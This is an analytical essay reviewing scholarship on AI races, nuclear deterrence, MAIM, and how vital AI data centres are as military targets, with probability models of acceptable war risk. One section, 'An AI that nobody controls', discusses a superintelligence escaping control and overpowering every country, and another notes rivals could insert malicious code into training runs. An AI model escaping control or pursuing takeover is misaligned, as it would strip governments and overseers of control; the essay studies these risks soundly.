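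*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" only for a position that the holder can sustain indefinitely. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival in this way, a country would need a lasting lead and a way to escape retaliation, so the term already covers much of the chain. A leader who believes only that AI will bring great wealth and better weapons believes much less than the term implies.

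### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case that the whole chain holds for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They compare a state that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). They expect rivals to disable a state's AI projects rather than let it gain such a monopoly, using anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on infrastructure. If every government knew this, none would dare to try for a monopoly. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between two countries with second-strike capabilities.

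Mazarr, a RAND analyst, thinks the analogy between MAIM and mutual assured destruction is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so. He and his RAND colleagues also doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

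These objections address the policy but not the fear behind it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, share many of the same premises but use them to argue against racing at all. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, a state that races to build it gives its rivals a reason to go to war. A government that wants to win such a race cannot easily argue at home that the winner will dominate the world and then assure the likely loser that it has nothing to fear.

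### How fast the lead comes, and how long it lasts

The argument for a sudden lead starts with AI that can do AI research. Such AI would design better algorithms and chips, which would produce still better AI, so a country a few months ahead might soon be years ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this process may already be visible, since AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

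Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no country would gain the power to dominate at a single moment. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories make things. James Fearon argues similarly in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A design for a drone swarm is useless until people have built the factories and trained the units, which takes thousands of small decisions by organisations that often disagree. In the same volume, Karl Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrived.

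Software is the exception. A country could use a new method of cyberattack within hours, so a sudden military lead is most plausible in cyber operations. But Fearon points out that disabling an enemy's command networks would give only a temporary advantage. The attacker would still have to destroy the enemy's weapons or bring down its government before it restored communications.

A lead also frightens a rival less if the rival expects to catch up. Patell and Guest note that an adversary might regard even a decisive advantage as temporary, and would then need reassurance only until the situation changed. Spies might shorten the wait by stealing the leading models. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, that a country with much less computing power might not be competitive even with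 the same models. Whether a lead lasted would then depend more on frontier compute than on the models.

### Could AI find, disable or stop the weapons?

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could undermine its rival's second-strike capability in three ways. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to make retaliation ineffective.

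Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a state with a large AI lead might be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. It would have to do six things at once: prevent a launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks attackers have failed so far because of the expense, and that no law of physics prevents them from succeeding.

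Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. Suppose a country can add a missile for $1 million and its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. Adding 100 missiles would cost $100 million, and countering them would cost $1 billion. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, countering them would cost only $10 million. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as radar satellites to detect the wakes of submarines, laser satellites to look for submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow them. With more accurate missiles it could use smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders might be more willing to consider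 such an attack.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which is more than his figures readily support. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI eliminated all of that, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production, which includes welding, launch operations and materials. He also argues that components would become cheaper. For example, a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

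Fearon sees the main obstacle as uncertainty about whether such an attack would work. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could never rehearse it against the real target. Even a superintelligent system would have to estimate the odds from simulations built on incomplete information. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, made a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). By Fearon's account, Geist used results from theoretical computer science to argue that no AI could combine sensor data well enough to find all the hidden weapons, and that decoys could make the problem as hard as the defender wanted. Such results usually concern the hardest versions of a problem, so they may not rule out a navy finding a dozen particular submarines, though a faster computer would not help if the sensors had missed one.

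The attacker would need to be almost perfect. If a country has ten missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60%. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so one survivor would probably make victory meaningless.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical paper on the AI race, includes a formula that shows how much this matters. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the loss if it fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. A rational state attacks only if the prize is worth more than

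(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is negligible, a state with a 60% chance of success should attack only if the prize is worth more than about 67. With a 99% chance, a prize worth just over 1 would be enough. Deterrence would therefore stay mostly intact if AI made a first strike likely to succeed, but would almost disappear if AI made success nearly certain.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also has a bleaker model of the AI race itself, in which the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate, so waiting does not make a country safer. The threshold for deploying a dangerous system does not depend on D, so a country would go ahead no matter how terrible the possible disaster. But the model assumes total domination from the start, which Fearon and Pimpale disagree about.

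### What a country that fell behind could do

Fearon lists many countermeasures. A country could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and give its commanders printed code tables. It could build missiles that change course unpredictably. It could keep submarines in its large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies, or hide small nuclear weapons inside the enemy's territory. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Winter-Levy adds that navies can mislead sensors by playing recordings of submarines underwater. He cites an estimate by the researcher Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable second-strike forces for at least another 20 years.

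From the 1960s to the 1980s, according to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States never attempted a disarming strike, but a number of Soviet land-based missiles would have survived one, so the episode is weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought it could find all of its opponent's nuclear weapons.

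Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, agree that nuclear arsenals might be hard to neutralise, but they are much more worried about the countermeasures states might take. A country that feared for its arsenal might allow more people to order a launch, in case an AI-guided drone killed the president. It might build a "dead hand" system that launched its missiles automatically unless someone regularly stopped it. It might even threaten to detonate a stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Each of these would preserve deterrence but increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. Fearon accepts that some countermeasures would be dangerous, but he expects a state with well-protected forces to stay safe from conquest.

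Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a related danger in *Against racing to AGI*. If AI makes it easier to locate missiles and submarines, nuclear powers will have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. A race to AGI would also leave them less time to negotiate limits or calm a crisis. AI could therefore raise nuclear risk even if a disarming strike remained impossible.

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks a country could do much to protect its weapons if it had time. Pimpale accepts that building more silos, submarines and launchers would work in the short term. Fearon concedes that the speed of a country's response would depend on its politics and organisations. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a very fast advance in AI "could really change the calculus". The technical disagreement is therefore largely about whether new threats would appear faster than countries could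 respond.

### If nuclear deterrence survives

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and, following Powell, compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in risk. He uses this contrast to argue that an economic lead would achieve little against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it stop building nuclear weapons. If the United States could not coerce North Korea with so large an advantage, AI-driven growth would not allow either the United States or China to conquer the other.

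The example is persuasive about invasion but less so about lesser threats. Goldstein and Salib argue that even if nuclear deterrence survived, a country with a large AI lead might win almost every proxy war. The United States could lose the AI race and remain safe from invasion, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over, say, Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They describe this as losing the power to police the globe while keeping the ability to defend American territory.

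U.S. allies would be in the most difficult position. If a rival's AI lead left the United States unable to defend Japan or Poland with conventional forces, it would have to abandon them or rely more heavily on nuclear threats, as NATO did when it faced larger Soviet armies. The lead could make nuclear war more likely in this way without threatening American survival. But the alliances would be the vital interest in that case, and the United States could protect them without attacking the rival's computers, for example by selling its allies better weapons.

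AI might also bypass nuclear forces by manipulating the people who control them. A government whose citizens or generals had come under foreign influence might never order retaliation. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He thinks it fanciful that AI could get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects that AI propaganda would more probably leave people divided and distrustful. A leader who found the brainwashing scenario plausible could accept Fearon's whole argument about submarines and still conclude that the country was in danger.

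### What the winner would do with its lead

A country able to destroy its rival's independence might choose not to. Patell and Guest call the use of an AI-enabled advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and they think adversaries might consider it worth risking nuclear war to avoid being trampled. But an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would want to use it for trampling. Reassurance about American intentions can help even if it is incomplete. If an adversary saw a 30% chance that the United States would gain such an advantage and a 50% chance that it would then trample others, the overall chance of trampling would be 15%. If American reassurances reduced the 50% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 3%, and an attack that carried a 5% risk of nuclear war would no longer look worthwhile.

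It is hard to make such reassurance credible. Patell and Guest describe two problems:

- **Power shift.** Any cost that the United States would pay today for breaking its word might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait, and break the promise when nobody could punish it.
- **Type shift.** The government that makes the promise might not be the one that gains the power. Leaders change, and the same leaders may want more when more becomes possible.

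Public promises therefore offer limited protection, especially because American voters might not punish a president for breaking one to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest think stronger measures would make trampling difficult. One such measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. Delaney suggests a model that followed such a document could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. He doubts the United States would agree to restrict itself this much. A rival would also need some way to check that the safeguard worked and that no other model existed.

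The winner might have selfish reasons for restraint. Delaney distinguishes between a country being able to defeat any adversary and being able to do so with negligible harm to itself. A country that could win only by suffering serious harm might still prefer trading with China to fighting it, particularly if a few Chinese warheads could reach American cities. There is also a precedent for restraint, since the United States did not try to overthrow the Soviet government from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. But its arsenal was small and a war would have been terrible, so Soviet leaders had better protection than American goodwill. This would probably do little to reassure a leader deciding whether to trust a much stronger rival.

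### An AI that nobody controls

In a passage quoted by Mazarr, Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's powerful AI threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of it or loses it. Delaney likewise argues that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower China as well as the United States.

In this case, a leader would have to believe that the AI was likely to escape control and could then overpower every country. The rival's intentions would no longer matter, and the threat of nuclear retaliation might deter nobody, because no government would be in charge of the system. The same fear would apply to the leader's own AI programme. If a government threatened to attack a rival's data centres on these grounds while expanding its own, the rival would reasonably suspect it of wanting a monopoly.

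Fearon takes no position on whether AI could threaten security by pursuing goals of its own, and he questions whether trying to define superintelligence has much value. He argues that if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people speculating about how a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They are right that being unable to imagine a threat does not protect anyone from it, but a leader who accepted this still could not estimate the danger or judge how much nuclear risk to accept to avoid it.

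### Believing it in time

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A leader who mistakenly thinks that a rival is about to neutralise their country's nuclear forces has the same reason to attack as if it were true.

A government that wanted to disarm its enemy would need near certainty of success, and Lalwani questions whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. But a much smaller probability might frighten the enemy. A disarming strike with a 40% chance of success would be a terrible gamble for the attacker, but few governments would accept a 40% chance of losing their deterrent. An AI capability might therefore provoke an attack even if its owner would never have trusted it enough to use it.

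Disbelief in superintelligence could also prevent war. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

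The evidence about AI would probably be less clear than the evidence Kennedy had in 1962, when he had photographs of missiles and everyone knew what the missiles could do. Delaney notes that no obvious event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so a country could expand its computing capacity in small steps without ever giving its rival a clear reason to attack. He also suggests that an advance taking between several months and a few years would be the most likely to give the rival both a reason to attack and time to do so. The rival may not notice a faster advance until it is too late, and a slower one may not give anyone a decisive lead.

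Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, have made the most systematic study of when leaders would attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version of their RAND paper:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
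- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger

Burdette and Demelash found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from getting it first. Even then, leaders would have to think they could use force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Few situations would meet all these conditions, and after examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

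They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, reports the same result. The usual expectation is the reverse, that a state desperate about falling behind would attack the leader. One explanation is that the leader would already know what the technology could do and might have used it to reduce what it would lose by attacking, while a state that only feared falling behind would have to act on a forecast. If this finding is right, being behind in AI could be dangerous even for a country that did not intend to attack anyone.

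### Delaney's estimate

Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on his beliefs. He breaks the MAIM argument into three premises, using China as the country that fears falling behind:

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered | About 70% |
| If so, it attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | About 60% |
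| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the threat or use of such attacks would hold back American AI development. This is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, because the attacks he lists range from hacking training runs to sabotage, assassination, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck its electronics. He thinks the milder attacks are much more likely, and a cyberattack could satisfy his second premise without creating much nuclear risk.

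Delaney's first premise also doesn't quite describe a threat to survival, because he counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party lost power or if China stopped being a great power. Chinese leaders might accept a high risk of war to avoid losing power, but Britain and France both stopped being great powers of the first rank without fighting a nuclear war over it. A leader could therefore share his 70% expectation and still think the country would survive.

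On the other hand, the third premise allows for the possibility that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which the 25% leaves out. The two countries would then be in direct conflict. On Delaney's numbers, the chance of this is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. Most of these conflicts might begin with cyberattacks and stay limited, but the 17% would include the cases in which both governments were most willing to run nuclear risks.

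### Where the authors really part

The authors disagree less about intentions than one might expect, since hardly any of them would advise a country to stake its survival on a rival's promise. Patell and Guest are the most hopeful, but they think restraint could work mainly because adversaries are uncertain about the other links. They accept that restraint would probably fail to reassure an adversary convinced that the United States both would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

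Some of the disagreement about perception is also only apparent. Fearon could be right about what leaders ought to believe even if Mueller is right to warn that they might believe something else. They would then differ only over whether good analysis could calm frightened leaders in time. Mazarr is fairly confident that it could, because he thinks leaders on all sides will see that AI is progressing gradually and unevenly.

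The deepest disagreement is about how quickly AI would transform military power. If it took 20 years, countries that were behind could protect their submarines, steal or copy the leading models, and learn how the leader behaved. If it took 18 months, many of Fearon's countermeasures would arrive too late, but the leader would have just as little time to build Pimpale's satellites and interceptors. In that time, a country could gain a decisive advantage only through something it could deploy almost at once, such as a cyberattack, or through factories that AI had made far faster than today's. A government that expected neither would have little reason to treat a rival's data centres as a threat to national survival.

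Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed encourages companies and governments to neglect safety, and that a state which believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed, but rivals who feared for their survival would have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

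*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a policy meant to work whoever is right. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. If the United States could ride out a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres, and the rival would have less to gain by attacking American ones. The strategy would be most useful if AI advanced at the pace Mazarr expects. If a rival's weapons improved faster than the United States could counter them, American leaders would again have to decide whether waiting was more dangerous than attacking.

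## Whether the hardware itself would be worth the risk

A government could believe that its survival depended on AI and still not need any particular data centre. If the owner of a destroyed site could move the site's work elsewhere within weeks, the government would have little reason to accept nuclear risk to protect it. The value of the hardware therefore depends partly on how much of it there is and how fast companies can replace it.

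### How much one site holds

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. In November 2026 the five largest sites in its data were all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
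| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 |

These five sites are huge, but together they hold a fairly small part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even if no more had been sold since, Colossus 2 would hold less than 6% of that total and all five sites about 22%. In September 2026, the database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44% of global AI computing. Destroying all 86 would leave more than half of the world's capacity intact, though much of it would be in smaller sites or other countries.

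Ownership is more concentrated, with five companies holding about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But each large developer spreads its work across several sites. In June 2026 Epoch listed six operating sites that Anthropic used and five that OpenAI used, so losing one site would have hurt either company without stopping it.

The number of sites an attacker would have to hit depends on its goal. One missile might ruin a particular training run. To stop American AI development for a year, the attacker would have to hit most of the large sites and keep hitting them as companies rebuilt. Mazarr thinks that kind of campaign is impossible without nuclear weapons, though Delaney considers computing hardware very centralised at present and fairly easy to sabotage.

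### How long replacement takes

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates from completed and announced projects that a typical large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and about 42 months in Germany. OpenAI had the first phase of Abilene running in 13 months. These figures leave out early land permits and planning. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range as just over one year to about 3.6 years. Rebuilding after an attack could go faster, because a government could waive permits and the site might still have its power connection. It would go more slowly if the attacker had also destroyed transformers or turbines, which are already scarce.

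The chips account for most of the cost, and factories are producing them quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped enough of the chips Google uses to equal about 2 million H100s. At that rate, seven weeks of shipments would match the computing power of Colossus 2. These chips presumably had buyers already, so diverting them would make those buyers wait.

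We can roughly estimate the delay from a larger attack using Epoch's figures, which show total computing capacity growing about 2.6-fold in a year. If chips kept arriving at that pace and there were data centers to house them, they would replace a fifth of the world's capacity in a little over two months, and half in about five. The attacker would have struck the homeland of a nuclear-armed state to delay AI development by months.

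This estimate assumes that Taiwan's factories keep working. If a war closed them, companies could not replace most of the advanced chips they lost, and each surviving data centre would become much more valuable. A strike on Indiana during a war over Taiwan could therefore do far more lasting damage to American AI than the same strike in peacetime.

Without such a war, a data centre may be among the most important in the world for only a year or two, while a missile submarine can serve for decades. The largest data centre in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 9% of what Colossus 2 has now. Companies also replace their chips every three to six years.

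### What would survive a strike

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned during training. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If an attack destroyed a company's data centres, the company would lose the machines that run the model, but it would still have the model if it kept copies elsewhere. It would also keep most of its know-how, because few AI researchers work inside data centres.

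The company could restart an interrupted training run from its latest saved copy if it had another large enough cluster, or it might link several smaller sites. Epoch says training across separate campuses is uncommon, but developers have demonstrated it below the frontier scale.

Backups are less useful against subtle sabotage, because every copy might contain the same flaw. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its models for military work. Guarding the buildings more closely against missiles would not prevent this.

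A country hit by a physical strike would mainly lose time. It could run fewer copies of its best models and fewer experiments until it replaced the hardware. A five-month delay would not matter much unless AI were transforming military power quickly.

### Four routes to becoming a vital interest

A state could extend nuclear protection to a data centre for any of four reasons, each requiring different evidence: the data centre is part of the home territory, it is part of the nuclear forces or their command system, the economy depends on it, or it helps the state avoid subjugation by a rival.

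| Route | What would show that it is open | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Home territory | The government would run nuclear risk over a similar attack on any large site at home | Plausible for a major attack by another nuclear power |
| Nuclear forces or command | Warning, communications or retaliation would fail without the site | No public evidence |
| Economy | Losing the site would stop essential services for weeks, with no substitute | Only short or regional failures |
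| Avoiding subjugation | A rival could gain a decisive advantage, and losing the site would make this much more likely | Disputed, and weak for any single American site |

The territorial route is the most plausible, but it gives the computers no special status. A government can strengthen or weaken it by choosing where to build. Delaney suggests that people who want rivals to be able to halt a race for superintelligence might favour remote sites, where sabotage would kill fewer people. An owner that wanted to deter attacks could instead build near a city. Either choice would change the likely death toll, and with it the risk of escalation, but not the value of the chips.

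### Shared systems and nuclear command

A data centre could also matter if the armed forces came to depend on it. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines this kind of dependence on the satellites, radars and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. For example, the American satellites that watch for a nuclear attack also trigger defences against non-nuclear missiles, so China or Russia would have good reason to attack them in a conventional war, even if it did not intend to use nuclear weapons.

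Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. The most familiar is crisis instability, in which a state uses its nuclear forces early because it fears losing them. The second is misinterpreted warning, in which a state mistakes an attack on a shared system for preparation for a nuclear strike. The third is what he calls the damage-limitation window. The United States plans to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can launch them, which requires working sensors and communications. If its leaders thought they were about to lose these systems, they might feel they had to attack at once or give up the option. Acton doubts such operations would work against China or Russia, but points out that political leaders might not know this.

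The same could happen with a data centre if its models helped to interpret warning data or find mobile missile launchers. An enemy that wanted only to slow American AI research might then unknowingly disable part of a military system. Acton also warns that a state could mistake cyber espionage against a shared system for an attempt to disable it. If a spy hacked into a data centre to steal model weights, the state might make the same mistake.

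Federal agencies show early signs of growing dependence on AI data centres. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that these centres are becoming more valuable targets as agencies use AI for daily decisions, cybersecurity and emergency management. But these uses are mostly civilian or administrative, and we know of no public evidence that nuclear warning or retaliation depends on a commercial AI site. To show such dependence, someone would have to identify a nuclear function that would fail without the site and has no backup.

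Acton also gives a reason to doubt that an attack on shared hardware would justify a nuclear reply. In War on the Rocks, he argued that if command and warning systems served only nuclear forces, an enemy would attack them only to prepare for nuclear use, so a nuclear response might make sense. Once the systems also serve conventional forces, an attack is a much weaker sign of that intention. A commercial data centre mostly does ordinary work for customers, so an attack on one would be weaker evidence still. Entanglement is therefore more likely to cause a nuclear war by mistake than to give a president a good reason to risk one.

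Acton's *For Better or for Worse*, published by the Nautilus Institute, explains that warning systems may become more likely targets if they can also track long-range non-nuclear hypersonic gliders, which are fast and manoeuvrable. Each new military use of a data centre would likewise give an enemy another reason to attack it. The Pentagon could avoid some of this risk by keeping nuclear work on separate computers. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) recommend that governments begin by making their own officials aware of the danger, which they could do without a rival's agreement.

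### The economy and the balance of power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI hardware in 2026, or roughly 2% of GDP. One site is a small part of this. Epoch put the capital cost of the New Carlisle site at $35 billion, about 0.1% of a year's American output. The owner would also lose revenue, though some of it would be delayed rather than lost for good. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay in opening a 100-megawatt American site would cost about 5.5% of its lifetime value.

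Spending is also a poor measure of dependence. The American economy functioned without today's models as recently as 2022, and most businesses could still fall back on other software or on people. This may change. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, partly because so many other sectors depend on models from a handful of companies. One of its main worries is that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. Such a flaw could affect every data centre that ran the model, whereas a missile would affect only one. AI hardware could become a vital interest on economic grounds if losing it left hospitals, power grids or food distributors unable to work for weeks. The resulting deaths would probably matter more to a president than the lost output.

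Only the fear of subjugation could justify a very large risk for the sake of the computers themselves. A rival would have to be able to gain a decisive advantage, and the hardware would have to help prevent this. Most analyses concentrate on the first condition, but a single American site would probably not meet the second. The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's June 2026 list, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000, rising to 141,000 by early 2028. If the United States lost Colossus 2, Abilene alone would still have nearly eight times the capacity of Zhangbei.

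China might have more to lose from an attack on one site, because it has fewer large ones. But Epoch concentrates on the United States and may have missed large facilities elsewhere. The comparison would also change if a small lead in one secret project mattered more than total capacity, or if an attacker hit many American sites at once.

### Sites in other countries

A site abroad may be on an ally's territory. Epoch expected DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, and a site at Sines in Portugal to reach 470,000 a year later. Portugal belongs to NATO, but the United States has no mutual defence treaty with Malaysia. An attack on Sines would therefore test the American promise to defend Europe, even if its chips were no more important than those in Malaysia.

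The Gulf is a harder case, because the sites there could become very large. In June Epoch projected that Stargate UAE, which OpenAI will use, would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028, more than half the capacity Epoch expected at the largest American site by then. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Iranian military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Such threats are hard to dismiss, because Iran has already struck Amazon's data centres in the region with drones.

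Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if training clusters that are slow to replace became concentrated abroad, the United States might take on security commitments to defend them. It draws an imperfect comparison with chip manufacturing in Taiwan. The United States might begin by supplying air defences and then send American crews to operate them. Once those crews were at risk, their safety would give Washington a reason to respond that had little to do with the computers, much as the safety of its troops did in West Berlin.

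The effect of an attack also depends on the work done at the site. Companies prefer to answer users' requests from nearby machines, but Brookings notes that they can train models almost anywhere. An attack on a large training site would do more to slow the owner's progress than an attack on a site that served local users, which would mainly hurt the host country's economy.

A rival might also capture a foreign site, a risk that a site in Indiana hardly faces. A hostile government that took over the host country could seize at least some of the chips in working order. Brookings notes that ordinary Nvidia chips are small enough to smuggle. As with Gulf oil, fear of capture would be a more likely reason to run serious nuclear risk than fear of destruction.

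### An illustration with numbers

We can combine the economic loss and the fear of subjugation in one formula. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let

V = E + d × q × L

Here E is the economic loss from losing the hardware, q is the chance that a rival gains a decisive advantage if the hardware is gone, and L is the harm if the rival gains that advantage. The last term, d, is the fraction by which keeping the hardware reduces q. If q is 60% and d is 0.5, the rival's chance is 60% without the hardware and 30% with it. The formula leaves out territory and nuclear command. If the harm from a nuclear war is set at 100, then under the critical-risk formula V is also the highest percentage risk of war that the owner should accept.

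| Beliefs | E | d | q | L | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful about AI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1% | 50 | 0.3% |
| Worried | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% | 50 | 1.2% |
| Convinced | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 80 | 24.2% |

The economic loss makes up two-thirds of the first result but less than 1% of the last, so the 24% figure does not come from putting a higher price on chips.

Changing the worried leader's numbers one at a time shows which belief matters most. The acceptable risk rises from 1.2% to 1.8% if L goes from 50 to 80, to 2.7% if d goes from 0.2 to 0.5, and to 6.2% if q, the chance of a decisive advantage, goes from 10% to 60%. In this example q makes the most difference, mainly because people disagree about it so widely. Someone who thinks it is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% will find it very hard to agree on a policy.

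But if d is small, the acceptable risk is low even when q is very high. Suppose the convinced leader is deciding about one site that others could quickly replace, so that keeping it removes only 1% of the danger. The acceptable risk then falls from 24.2% to about 0.7%. The 24.2% figure applies only to hardware whose loss would double the chance of a decisive advantage, which probably means most of a country's frontier compute. A leader can check d against satellite images, chip shipments and construction times, whereas q depends on a forecast about technology that does not yet exist.

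The example assumes that standing firm would save the hardware unless nuclear war broke out. It also treats subjugation as a single outcome, when a leader might fear anything from lost influence to foreign rule. If L were 10 instead of 80 and the convinced leader's other beliefs stayed the same, the acceptable risk would be 3.2%.

### Retaliating after the loss

Retaliation cannot bring back lost chips or time, so a president who would have accepted a 24% risk to protect the hardware has no reason to accept the same risk to retaliate for its loss.

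Retaliation could still protect the remaining sites. Suppose the convinced leader's country had ten equally valuable sites, worth 24.2 together, and the rival destroyed one. The other nine would be worth about 21.8. If the rival would otherwise have a 50% chance of destroying them all, and retaliation cut this to 10%, the benefit of retaliating would be 0.4 × 21.8, or 8.7. The leader could accept up to about 8.7% additional nuclear risk. The same calculation for the worried leader gives only about 0.4%.

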